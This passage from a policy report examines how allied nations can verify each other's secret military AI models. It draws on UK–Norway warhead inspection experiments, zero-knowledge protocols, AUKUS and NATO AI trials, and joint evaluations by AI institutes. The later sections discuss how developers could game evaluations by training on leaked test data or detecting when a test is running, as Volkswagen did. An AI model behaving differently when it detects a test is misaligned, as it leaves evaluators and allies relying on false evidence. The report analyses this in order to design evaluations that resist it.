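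An AI model is harder to divide in this way than an F-35's software. Mission data files are separate from the program, so engineers can change an entry and test its effect. But retraining a neural network on B's ferries could change how it labels other ships. A separate file avoids that problem only for vessels that the system can reliably match to an entry. B would have to test the file and the model together after every update, because a new version might stop recognising a ferry that the old one matched correctly.

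## The UK–Norway experiments on confirming a warhead without revealing its design

In 2007 two NATO allies, Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began to study how an inspector could confirm a claim about a warhead while learning nothing about its design. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others make nuclear weapons, and forbids the others to seek that help. A country without nuclear weapons therefore can't bargain for a warhead's design the way Britain, as a buyer of the F-35, bargained for more access to the aircraft's software.

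The experiments concerned disarmament. A country that promised to dismantle ten warheads could take apart ten convincing fakes and hide the real ones, so other countries would want evidence that each sealed container held a real warhead. The host, which owns the warhead, corresponds to the producing nation, and the inspector, which checks it, corresponds to the relying nation. Unlike an ally that depends on an AI model, the inspector doesn't need the warhead to work, but it has the same difficulty getting evidence.

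In 2000, Britain announced a research programme on verifying disarmament (United Kingdom, 2005), and it later looked for foreign partners. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2010) explains that Norwegian researchers wanted to know how a country without nuclear weapons could help increase confidence in disarmament. Participants thought other states would be more likely to trust a system that non-nuclear countries had helped create. No nuclear-armed state had worked with a non-nuclear one in this field before. The participants started with the dismantlement of a single warhead because they considered it the easiest task, according to slides by Hoibraten (2011).

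### Torland and Luvania

The partners invented a treaty between Torland, which had ten "Odin" nuclear bombs left, and Luvania, which had none and would watch Torland dismantle one of them. To protect real secrets, they swapped roles, with Norway playing Torland and Britain playing Luvania at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. A source of cobalt-60, a radioactive form of cobalt unrelated to weapon designs, stood in for the bomb's plutonium.

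In June 2009 the inspectors followed the bomb for several days as it was dismantled. The hosts supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, including the inspectors' pens and notepads, and took every measurement themselves while the inspectors watched. At each stage they used a special detector to check that the container said to hold the bomb gave off the right radiation, and ordinary detectors to check that the other containers were free of radioactive material. The inspectors also put seals on containers and rooms so that nobody could swap or remove anything unnoticed overnight. They added glitter set in glue to each seal, photographed the random pattern, and later flicked between old and new photographs to look for changes.

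During the exercise, seals peeled off painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. Torland had covered some of its tools, and the covers could have hidden stolen material. Even so, the inspectors reported high confidence that the declared object had passed through the whole process. They could not confirm that the object had been an Odin bomb to begin with. The partners called this the initialization problem.

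In December 2010 Britain hosted inspectors from Norway in a building at its Atomic Weapons Establishment. The hosts were told to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the hosts gave the inspectors no building plans, would not discuss how the container was made, and used ambiguous terms for what went on in the building. The inspectors could not tell whether their seals or detector would work on such a container, or how the host might fool a measurement, so they never settled on an inspection strategy.

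The two exercises involved different tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of having a helpful host. The second exercise shows that inspectors need a good deal of ordinary background information before they can conclude much from a pass or fail result. Some of that information may be kept secret only out of habit.

Relations between the teams grew friendlier during the 2009 exercise, and Norway and the United Kingdom later warned that inspectors may mistake their trust in a helpful host for confidence in the process. King's College London, which studied the question through student exercises, defined trust as a belief about someone's intentions and confidence as a judgement based on evidence, which is close to what engineers call assurance. Allies who have worked together for decades probably find trust and confidence especially hard to separate.

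### The information barrier

The special detector was an information barrier, a device that takes in a secret measurement and shows only whether the object passed. It consisted of a germanium detector, which measures gamma-ray energies, and a small battery-powered processor. Each radioactive material emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. The processor compared the measured energies with those of the declared material, lit a green or red lamp, and deleted the data.

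In 2009 the barrier could recognise only cobalt, and the partners then adapted it to plutonium. Weapons plutonium contains a high proportion of the isotope plutonium-239 relative to plutonium-240. A host may regard the exact proportion as secret, so the barrier tested only whether it exceeded an agreed threshold. In autumn 2012 the partners tested the device at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on plutonium samples of several hundred grams each. They improved the calculations and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples.

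A green light is weak evidence of a warhead, because a lump of the right plutonium in a box would produce one too. The partners wanted to add a minimum mass requirement, but the inspector can check only what the host has declared, and the host may not want to declare a mass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* also points out that once both sides have agreed on thresholds, the host knows exactly which fakes will pass.

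### A device that might leak or lie

The host needs to check that the device can't leak the full measurement to the inspector, for example through a hidden memory chip or radio transmitter. Specialists call this certification. The inspector needs to check that the device gives a true result, since the host could have wired the lamp to turn green whatever is in the box. This is called authentication. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) set out these two requirements for a Norwegian study group in the year the project began.

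Either check is fairly easy on its own. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains that doing both is hard because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. Whoever examines it last could alter it, so the other side would then have to start its check again.

Britain and Norway dealt with part of this by designing the barrier together. Each country built a prototype from the same design, using standard commercial parts in separate modules. An inspector who knows the design can recognise a part that doesn't belong. The host gives up no secrets by letting the inspector know everything about how the device processes the measurement, because the barrier needs to hide only the measurement itself. The partners wrote the software in both the programming language Ada and assembly code, which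 is much closer to the processor's own instructions, to see which would be easier to check.

The inspector could also ask the host to swap any module before use, and could take the removed one away to study. After a measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the one that had processed the data, because it might still hold traces of the secret. A dishonest host would be most likely to rig that same module.

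Random selection offers a way around this. MacArthur and colleagues, who worked at the American weapons laboratory Los Alamos, propose that the host certify several identical copies of the device. The inspector then picks one at random to measure with and takes at least one other home to take apart. Suppose the host offers ten copies and has rigged five. The chance that the inspector measures with a rigged copy and takes home an unrigged one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 percent. If the inspector takes home three copies, the host does best by rigging only two, and its chance of cheating undetected falls to about 13 percent. These figures assume that a thorough examination would expose any rigged copy.

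They also assume that nobody alters the chosen copy after the draw, although it stays in the host's building. For this reason, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues conclude in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that random selection changes the inspector's problem without solving it. The inspector gains time and a private laboratory but must watch both copies. Testing the device on site is also hard, because the test samples would be kilograms of the host's own plutonium, and the host would probably know which sample was inside.

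The UK–Norway project did not settle these matters. In the 2009 exercise, the teams only pretended to authenticate the host's equipment. In 2015, Norway and the United Kingdom still described the barrier as a research tool that would be challenging to use in real inspections. The initialization problem also remained open. Norwegian researchers kept working on the barrier, and *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of its method on used reactor fuel.

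### A measurement that never contains the secret

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a method that needs no information barrier because it never records the secret. The method adapts the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a test item is the same as a reference item known to be a real warhead.

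A beam of neutrons passes through the item to a bank of detectors. Each detector is a tube of gel full of tiny liquid droplets, and a neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The tubes contain no electronics to bug or rig. The bubbles stay in the gel, so the host can add some before the measurement.

Suppose both sides agree on a target of 1,000 bubbles, and a genuine warhead produces 300 at one detector position. The host secretly preloads that detector with 700. A genuine item brings the total to about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing from this because he knew the target in advance. If a fake lets through more neutrons and produces 400 bubbles, the total is 1,100. A count of 1,000 typically varies by about √1,000, or 32, so a genuine item would give a total that high in only about one reading in a thousand.

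The variation in the totals must not reveal the secret either. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles every time, only the other 300 would vary, and the totals would scatter by about √300, or 17. An inspector who saw enough totals could calculate the 300 from that scatter. The host therefore has to create the preload with neutrons too, so that it varies in the same way and the totals scatter by about 32 however the 1,000 bubbles are divided.

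A dishonest host could preload 600 bubbles for the fake that produces 400, and the total would again be 1,000. To prevent this, the host must supply two detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which one to use on the test item and which on the reference item.

| Inspector's choice | Reference item (300) | Fake (400) |
|---|---|---|
| The pairing the host hoped for | 700 + 300 = 1,000 | 600 + 400 = 1,000 |
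| The opposite pairing | 600 + 300 = 900 | 700 + 400 = 1,100 |

The host has a one in two chance of escaping detection once, and a 1 in 32 chance of doing so five times in a row. It could instead preload both detectors with 650, which gives totals of 950 and 1,050. Those totals are harder to distinguish from random variation, but repeated measurements would expose the cheating.

Using more items improves the inspector's odds of catching a cheating host. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) consider nine fakes and one reference item, each with a matching preload. The inspector has a one in ten chance of giving the reference item the only preload that fits it. If a wrong pairing also passes by luck 10 percent of the time, the host escapes detection in a single round with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1,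 or 19 percent.

Simulations suggested that the approach could work. In Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, the fake was a test object whose tungsten parts had been replaced with lead parts of the same shape. With readings from 60 to 65 detectors, the best simple test missed the fake less than 1 percent of the time. It also failed 5 percent of genuine items, which the inspector would have to measure again.

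### The reference warhead

The protocol shows only that the items match. A panel at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, pointed out that they could all match an empty container (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, 2015). The reference item therefore has to be a real warhead, and the inspector needs an independent reason to believe it is.

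Glaser and his co-authors suggest that the inspector pick the reference warhead at random from a deployment site. A country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes when it relies on them to deter an attack. This is a good argument, but it depends on the host's motives and on the seals and escorts that protect the warhead as it moves from the missile to the test room. The reference warhead must also remain available for later inspections and be guarded between them. The inspector has to establish that one warhead is real instead of hundreds, which reduces the initialization problem but doesn't solve it.

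The panel's other main worry was leaks. The host's secret is safe only when everything matches. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would see the 700 preloaded bubbles and could subtract them from the expected total. A slightly misplaced warhead would show up as edges in the pattern of counts. An inspector might reasonably want to see the system reject a fake, but Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues note in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that this would probably reveal part of the preload. They suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector could see that something was wrong but not where.

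### Tests with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues carried out the first experiment at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a black hood to represent the inside of a warhead, and placed seven bubble detectors behind them. They preloaded the detectors for one arrangement and tested five arrangements, summing ten runs of each to reach a target of 1,191 bubbles.

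| Arrangement | Chance that a genuine item would differ this much |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47 percent |
| Left and right swapped | Practically none |
| One steel cube added | Practically none |
| One steel cube removed | Practically none |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3 percent |

The genuine arrangement gave counts consistent with chance, as the theory required. The aluminium cube was harder to detect. A result that a genuine warhead would produce only 1.3 percent of the time would be suspicious, but an inspector who checked hundreds of warheads would see several genuine ones do as badly, so the Philippe team recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests. The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it confirmed the principle but did not show how small a change in a real warhead the method could detect.

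Other groups have tried different physical methods. The experiment in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) used neutrons of many energies. Each isotope absorbs particular energies strongly, so the method is sensitive to what an object is made of as well as its shape. A filter of undisclosed composition in the beam disguised the result, much as the preload does. Despite the Sandia panel's criticisms, panel member Peter Marleau later developed his own zero-knowledge system, called CONFIDANTE, according to R&D World.

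### Why an AI model is harder to verify than a warhead

An inspector can call a warhead genuine if it matches one known to be genuine. Part of B's problem with A's ship-recognition model is similar, because B needs to know whether the model in the field matches the one an evaluator tested. Matching is easier with software than with warheads because copies of a file can be identical, with no manufacturing tolerances to allow for. B can check for a match by comparing the files' hashes, short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes. The difficulty is proving which file a distant computer is running. Cryptographers have also developed zero-knowledge proofs about a model's calculations.

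But no template exists for a good model. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado would presumably have matched any reference battery the US Army offered. A model's quality depends on how it labels thousands of ships in different conditions, so B has to test its behaviour. The nearest equivalent to a warhead from a deployed missile would be the copy of the model on one of A's own patrol aircraft, which B would choose at random. If that copy matched the tested version, B would know that A risked its own crews on the same model, but not how well the model worked in B's waters.

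The information barrier is the better guide for that. A sealed computer could run A's secret model on B's secret images and show a green light only if the model raised no false alarm on 3,000 harmless ships. With separate lights for night, rain and rough seas, B's captain would know when to distrust the labels. A secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a processor, could be a modern version of this barrier.

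If B could submit one image at a time, the light would reveal how the model had labelled each ship. Requiring at least 3,000 images per run would not prevent this, because B could reuse 2,999 that had already passed and change only the last, so A would also have to limit the number of runs. A warhead inspector has much less scope to do this, because the host prepares the object and the inspector chooses only among a few measurements.

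The inspector's late choice may be the idea that transfers best to AI. The Sandia panel thought it valuable whatever the detector, because the host has to prepare everything before knowing what the inspector will pick. A could first commit to one version of the model by giving B its hash. B would then draw the test images at random from a large collection that A had never seen, so A could not tailor the model to the test. B would not have to show A the images it left out. They would have to repeat the procedure with new images after every retraining, whereas a reference warhead can serve for years.

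## How allies test and share AI today: AUKUS, NATO and government AI institutes

Australia, Britain and the United States have given one another some of their military AI models under Pillar II of AUKUS, which covers advanced technologies. Britain and Norway's warhead experiments, by contrast, assumed that the owner would never reveal the design. NATO has concentrated on common standards and places to test, and government institutes that examine commercial AI have practised testing the same models together.

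### Swapping models at Upavon

The first AUKUS trial of AI took place on 28 April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield in southern England. Drones and ground vehicles from the three countries worked as a swarm to detect and track military targets. USINDOPACOM, the American military command for the Indo-Pacific, reports that the partners exchanged models and retrained them together while the drones were flying. Savage (2023) reports that the changes made in flight added new targets. The partners ran the models on one another's drones, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023). They also shared the data behind the models.

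An ally that holds a model can test it on its own images as often as it likes, without asking permission. If it also has the training data, it can work out which kinds of target the data leaves out. Nation B could then find out for itself whether nation A's ship-recognition model works in B's waters, but it would still have to do the testing. The governments' announcements about Upavon describe what the models did for the first time but give no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how well the models performed.

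Retraining a model in flight also means that the version on board at landing is no longer the one that was evaluated. The AUKUS partners at least know about the change because they make it together, whereas a fourth ally that saw only the model's labels on a shared map would not.

### Attacking an ally's vehicles to find their weaknesses

A later trial in Australia, called Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments (TORVICE), tested whether robotic vehicles would keep working under attack. The Americans and the British brought autonomous vehicles, and the Australians attacked them. According to the UK government, the aim was to find and fix weaknesses in the vehicles and their sensors.

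This is the AUKUS trial most like the EU's second-party evaluation of encryption products. The attackers came from a country that had not supplied the vehicles, so they had less reason to go easy on them. They were also looking for failures, which the organisers of a demonstration usually hope to avoid.

### A British drone finds a target for an Australian one

The partners held their next large trial at Project Convergence, a multinational exercise that the US Army hosted in 2024. A British RedKite drone searched for opposing forces and adjusted its search as it collected data, while a second drone took detailed pictures to confirm what the first had found. The results went to an operations centre, where a human "AI officer" checked them and authorised an Australian drone to carry out a simulated strike, according to GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems*.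 The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* reports that a joint team retrained the models and loaded them onto the drones during the trial.

B's captain would be in much the same position as that officer, who had to decide whether to fire on something that another country's drone had found. But the officer had the advantage of pictures from a second drone, which a person could look at and decide that the first drone was wrong. An ally can rely on a less well-tested model when there is time for a second look, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and no second source.

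Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, said the three countries could now use any combination of their datasets, models, algorithms and platforms. This is convenient for commanders but makes testing harder, because three datasets, three models and three types of drone already make 27 combinations, and good results from one don't guarantee good results from the rest. Sablon also told the Australian Department of Defence (2024) that the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its systems only on American operational data. This helps an ally whose terrain or waters look different from America's, though originator control could complicate any later release of the models.

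### Submarine-hunting algorithms and the data they need

The most sensitive exchange the partners have made public concerns submarine detection. All three countries fly the P-8, a patrol aircraft that drops sonobuoys, which are floating devices that listen for submarines and radio back what they hear. In December 2023 Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, announced that British algorithms had processed data aboard American patrol aircraft (Dstl, 2023).

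The governments' announcements don't give the classification of what they exchanged. According to the Australian Naval Institute, sonobuoy data is highly sensitive even among the closest intelligence partners because it reveals what each country can detect, where it has placed its buoys and which submarines it is following. For sonobuoys, the partners overcame the problem that Lin-Greenberg described for raw data in general. They also began exchanging models more than a year before the AUKUS export exemption took effect, so the licensing rules had not prevented the exchange.

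In July 2025 the partners' jointly developed algorithms flew on an Australian P-8 for the first time, during Exercise Talisman Sabre. They analysed data from all three countries' sonobuoys to help the crew find submarines faster. Australia's project lead, Michael Moore, said in the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) that the team had tested new versions of the algorithms against each other. This kind of test shows which version performed best on the day but not whether that version is good enough, because all of them might miss the same quiet submarine, particularly if the same people trained them on the same data.

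Britain helped develop these algorithms but had not yet put them on its own aircraft by June 2026. In *Boeing P-8*, a written answer to Parliament, defence minister Pollard (2026) said the RAF planned to fly them and was meanwhile learning from its partners' use of them. Britain was therefore relying partly on other countries' evidence, even for a system it had helped build. Its partners fly the same aircraft, but sound travels differently in warm and cold water, so results from an exercise in Australia are only a partial guide to the North Atlantic.

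### Slow progress from trials to service

In December 2023 the three defence ministers said they intended to bring the AI and autonomy technologies from these trials into national programmes during 2024. The trials have continued. In October 2024, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*, operators in Australia controlled vehicles off the American coast, and operators in the United States controlled vehicles in Australia. At Talisman Sabre in 2025 the partners used their AI on air, land and sea vehicles to detect and delay a mock amphibious landing. In March 2026 they exchanged sensor data through a shared command hub on Salisbury Plain in England, and *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026) reported another demonstration that October.

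Much less has reached ordinary units. UK Defence Journal's *AUKUS Pillar Two lacks focus and delivery say MPs* reports British MPs' complaint that the government could not point to any Pillar II capability in service at scale. In April 2026, the UK Parliament's Defence Committee called the programme's start disappointing. On 30 May 2026, the partners announced their first "signature project", which will supply equipment for underwater drones, with delivery starting in 2027, according to the UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026). *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian defence think tank ASPI, argues that the partners should judge themselves by performance against agreed military requirements and by how long they take to field a capability, rather than by the number of demonstrations.

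ASPI is mainly worried about delivery, but its first measure would also help with assurance. A requirement such as "no more than one false alarm per thousand harmless ships" gives allies something to test against, whereas a successful demonstration can be interpreted in many ways. The partners' project agreement on AI provides a framework for this work. Pollard (2026), in *AUKUS*, told Parliament that it covers evaluating and improving the dependability of autonomous systems, as well as developing them.

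Sharing the models has two other limits. When three countries build a model together, none of them is an outsider, so a mistake they all made could go unnoticed, much as the flaw in Infineon's chips did. Sharing also helps only the countries that take part. Norway and New Zealand fly the P-8 too but don't belong to AUKUS, so they would depend on whatever the three partners chose to tell them.

### NATO's review board and its testing network

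Full sharing is much less likely among NATO's 32 members. In October 2022, NATO defence ministers set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, a group of experts nominated by its members. The board's first task was to write a certification standard for responsible AI, including quality controls and ways to reduce risk. When the board started work in February 2023, NATO expected it to finish the standard by the end of that year. The standard was meant to help companies and institutions check that new AI projects complied with international law and NATO's principles.

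A standard of this kind could improve how nation A develops its ship-recognition model. B would know, for example, that A had followed an agreed procedure for assessing risks, but not how often the model mistakes a tanker for a frigate. Somebody has to examine the model itself to find that out, as SECAN does for encryption equipment. The review board's job is to set standards and exchange good practice, so it cannot replace an evaluator with access to members' secret models.

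NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 promised members an alliance-wide system for testing and evaluating AI. The system would draw on a network that includes the test centres of DIANA, NATO's programme for new defence technology companies. This network could spare small members the cost of building their own facilities and help engineers from different countries learn to test in the same way. However, A would still have to decide whether to bring a secret model to a test centre in another country, and who could read the results.

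### Maven Smart System NATO

NATO has also bought an AI system for its own use in Allied Command Operations, which is responsible for all NATO military operations. Maven Smart System NATO, from the American company Palantir, combines military data from many sources and uses AI, including large language models, to help commanders plan and make decisions. NATO's communications agency completed the purchase in March 2025, six months after NATO set out its requirements.

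This arrangement adds another party between the producer and the people who depend on the product. A Norwegian or Greek brigade under NATO command may act on what the system shows, but its government did not buy the system. How much that government can examine the software depends on the contract between NATO's agency and Palantir, and on what the agency passes on. Britain's experience with the Chinook suggests that a right to the evidence has to be in the contract from the start. Six months is also very fast for military procurement, and leaves little time for 32 countries to agree on what evidence they want.

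Unlike an ally that only sees A's ship labels, members have officers in the headquarters that uses the system. These officers can compare its output with what they know from their own intelligence and notice when it is wrong. This provides useful evidence about everyday performance, but officers are unlikely to notice rare errors this way and can't make these comparisons in a fast-moving battle.

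### Renting an ally's test range

A country that refuses to hand over its model may still be willing to test it at an ally's range. International test and evaluation agreements let a country use another's ranges and laboratories, paying for each test. According to Stanley-Lockman, in 2021 the United States had such agreements with Australia, Canada and nine European countries, and a joint agreement with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The countries can also test jointly and post staff to one another's facilities. Because governments don't have to fund a shared test centre, they can avoid long budget arguments.

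These agreements grant access to a test site, but the system's owner still decides who may examine the system. The site can still matter a great deal because, as Stanley-Lockman points out, testing verifies a deep learning system only for the conditions of the test, so good results at home don't show that it will work in an unfamiliar environment. If it also behaves predictably on a foreign range, allies have better evidence that it isn't suited only to its owner's tests.

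Suppose A rented a range off B's coast and brought its ship-recognition model in a locked computer. B could choose which ships sailed past, at what distance and in what weather, and see how the model labelled each one. A would keep the weights, and B would see the model's mistakes in the waters where B's own captain has to use it. The agreements allow several test periods over several years, so A could return after retraining the model. Sailing some 3,000 different harmless ships past the model would take a long time, so B would probably have to use a live trial of a few dozen ships to check the results of a much larger test on recorded images.

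The United States tests its allies' products in a related programme called Foreign Comparative Testing. Over 40 years, 280 of its projects led to purchases. An ally that hopes to sell a product has a strong incentive to let the tester examine it, but Nation A has no such incentive if it already operates the ship model and Nation B only depends on it.

Stanley-Lockman expects some countries to hesitate to share test data because it would expose their systems' weaknesses. Ownership can also be an obstacle, because most American defence contracts leave the rights to data with the contractor. Two governments may agree to exchange test data and then find that they also need a company's agreement. Japan, South Korea and India were outside these agreements in 2021 and would have needed separate arrangements.

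### American and British tests of companies' models

Civil institutes have had an easier start because AI companies want to sell their models abroad and benefit from being trusted there. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published the results together. Britain could therefore judge the American models for itself, and each institute could see whether the other had found something it had missed.

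The two institutes, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), also make separate agreements with companies. In May 2026, Microsoft announced an agreement with each institute in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Both agreements cover tests of Microsoft's most advanced models. With CAISI, Microsoft is developing methods, datasets and procedures for attacking AI systems to reveal unexpected behaviour, while with AISI it is studying dangerous capabilities, the safeguards against them, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. A government that relied only on the other government's results could therefore miss an area of testing.

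This access depends on the company's consent, which matters most for the models that worry governments most. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at hacking, and gave it to selected organizations so they could secure their software. A government without access had to rely on findings from those who had it. That June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Any government could then run tests, but the weaker model would have answered some of the requests, so the results would not have measured what the stronger model could do without its safeguards.

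### Three joint exercises

An international network of AI institutes was founded in November 2024 and has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The network's joint exercises are meant mainly to improve the testers' methods, so they are good evidence of how much two competent evaluators can differ on the same model.

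The first exercise, in November 2024, used Meta's model Llama 3.1, and the second, in February 2025, compared models in ten languages. From these, the members learned that small changes in method can greatly affect the results. The third and largest exercise dealt with agents, AI systems that plan a task and use software tools to carry it out. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* names participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The United States is not among them, although it belongs to the network.

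Singapore led one half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers ran two models as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, with about 1,200 tools, and two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely. France and Kenya contributed tasks, and six countries translated the material into their languages and checked the judging models' decisions. The agents passed about 40 percent of the tests overall in English, slightly more than in other languages, though in some cases they did worse in English. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57 percent for one agent and 35 percent for the other.

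The automatic judges were a greater problem. One disagreed with the human reviewers about 23 percent of the time and the other about 28 percent, and in most languages they were too lenient because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. An ally that received only a pass rate from such a judge would overestimate the agent's safety. If A used an automatic judge to mark its ship model, an error rate anywhere near this would be far too high for B to measure a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. Ship identifications are easier to mark than conversations because a vessel either is a tanker or isn't, but someone still has to establish the correct answers first.

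### What changed when the testers changed the settings

Britain led the other half of the exercise, on hacking. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two openly available models on two public sets of hacking tasks. They began with identical settings, giving each model ten attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Each team then varied a different part of the setup, such as the instructions, the tools or the "temperature", which controls how random the model's answers are.

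One model's accuracy fell as the temperature rose, while the other's barely changed. Two honest laboratories using different temperatures could therefore disagree about which model was better at hacking. Doubling the token limit made almost no difference, although AISI warns that a low limit could make a more capable model look weaker than it is. The exercise used few models and few variations, so its results show which settings to check but are weak evidence about other models.

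The testers made their most useful discovery by reading the transcripts. The models had run into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. The models could have solved these tasks in other ways, but the faults may have lowered their scores. Nobody could have learned this from the scores alone. Allies had the same problem with the KG-84 memorandum, but it is easier to fix here because the members could share the transcripts and divide the reading among five institutes.

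They could do so because the models' weights were public, so each team could download them and be sure it was testing the same model. With a closed model, testers have to trust the company to give everyone the same version, unless they use something like the secure enclave in which Singapore tested Google's Gemini. The exercise stopped well short of mutual recognition, since no country had to accept another's results in place of its own.

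### What evaluators should tell one another

At a meeting in San Diego in 2025, the network's members agreed that evaluators should explain their methods, report how uncertain their results are, and give enough detail for others to repeat the work. They did not agree on what to keep secret, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists as an open question. A later paper from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), *What information should AI evaluators share?*, suggests an answer.

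ISED wants every evaluator to state the purpose of a test and the use it is meant to inform, the method, the model's exact version and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. NATO's memorandum on the KG-84 would have met few of these requirements.

ISED also recommends giving a range with almost every score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 percent, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Military evaluators could also report ranges with little loss of secrecy. B's captain would learn more from "between one and four false alarms per thousand harmless ships" than from "two per thousand", while an enemy would learn hardly anything more.

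ISED would give different readers different amounts of detail. If B or an independent laboratory had tested the ship-recognition model, ISED's three levels could apply to it as follows.

| Reader | What ISED would share | What this could mean for the ship model |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Enough to understand the result, without helping anyone misuse the model | Who tested it, and for what purpose |
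| Trusted governments and institutes | More sensitive findings, under controls | Error rates by type of ship and weather |
| The developer | Detailed findings, including vulnerabilities | The conditions in which the model fails, so that A can fix it |

Commercial developers can usually see the most detailed test results because they need them to fix the model. This can be awkward between allies. If ally B tests ally A's model and shares the images the model got wrong, A would learn which ships B had been watching, and B would need new test images once A had trained on them.

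ISED advises holding back a large share of the test data, since developers can use even a released part to generate similar examples for training. Where an evaluator can't release sensitive data at all, it should explain how it built and checked the dataset, and perhaps provide artificial examples. Nation B could do this for nation C, which would then know how thoroughly B had tested A's model without seeing any of B's photographs.

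## Double-blind evaluation in secure enclaves

Testing another nation's secret model usually requires the evaluator to reveal secret test data. If nation B wants to test nation A's model on secret pictures, it can keep them from A only by running the model itself, which would require a copy of A's weights. In a double-blind evaluation, A does not see the test data and B does not see the model. Both are loaded into a secure enclave, which is designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents, and only the agreed results come out.

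### Secrets on both sides

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines a privacy problem as one where one side needs something that the other wants to hide. The problem is mutual if each side needs something that the other wants to hide.

Owners hide a model's weights, design, training data and safeguards, and evaluators could use nearly all of these. To measure the most a model can do, for example, they want a version without safeguards, which the owner has good reason to guard closely. The owner, in turn, wants to know that the evaluators are staying within agreed limits. The simplest way to find out is to watch them work, but this reveals the test, which the owner can rarely claim it needs to read. A would certainly want to watch B's engineers, in case they were trying to copy the model.

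Evaluators hide their questions mainly so that developers can't train on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. Knowing the test method can be enough to cheat, even without the questions. Volkswagen's software recognised the official emissions test from clues such as the steering wheel's position and how long the engine had run, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that Volkswagen could not have done this if it had known less about the test. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system during it.

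Most outside evaluators send their questions to the owner's computers over the internet. Some owners promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator can't check. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

Letting the owner see the test could make it more effective. After an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the owner could instead tell evaluators more about the model, which would preserve their independence. That would work less well for A and B, because A is trying to say as little about its model as possible. If B prepared its radar images in the wrong format, A's engineers might be the only people who could spot the mistake, but in a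 double-blind test they would not see the images.

Bucknall and colleagues also consider a trusted intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but A and B would have to find someone they both trust with their secrets. An enclave is an attempt to have a machine do the intermediary's job.

### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

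Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a company they don't fully trust. The company could read a customer's data, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and return false results. Trask and colleagues describe six steps by which an enclave guards against both.

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
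2. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new encryption key and uses it to scramble everything the enclave keeps in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops.
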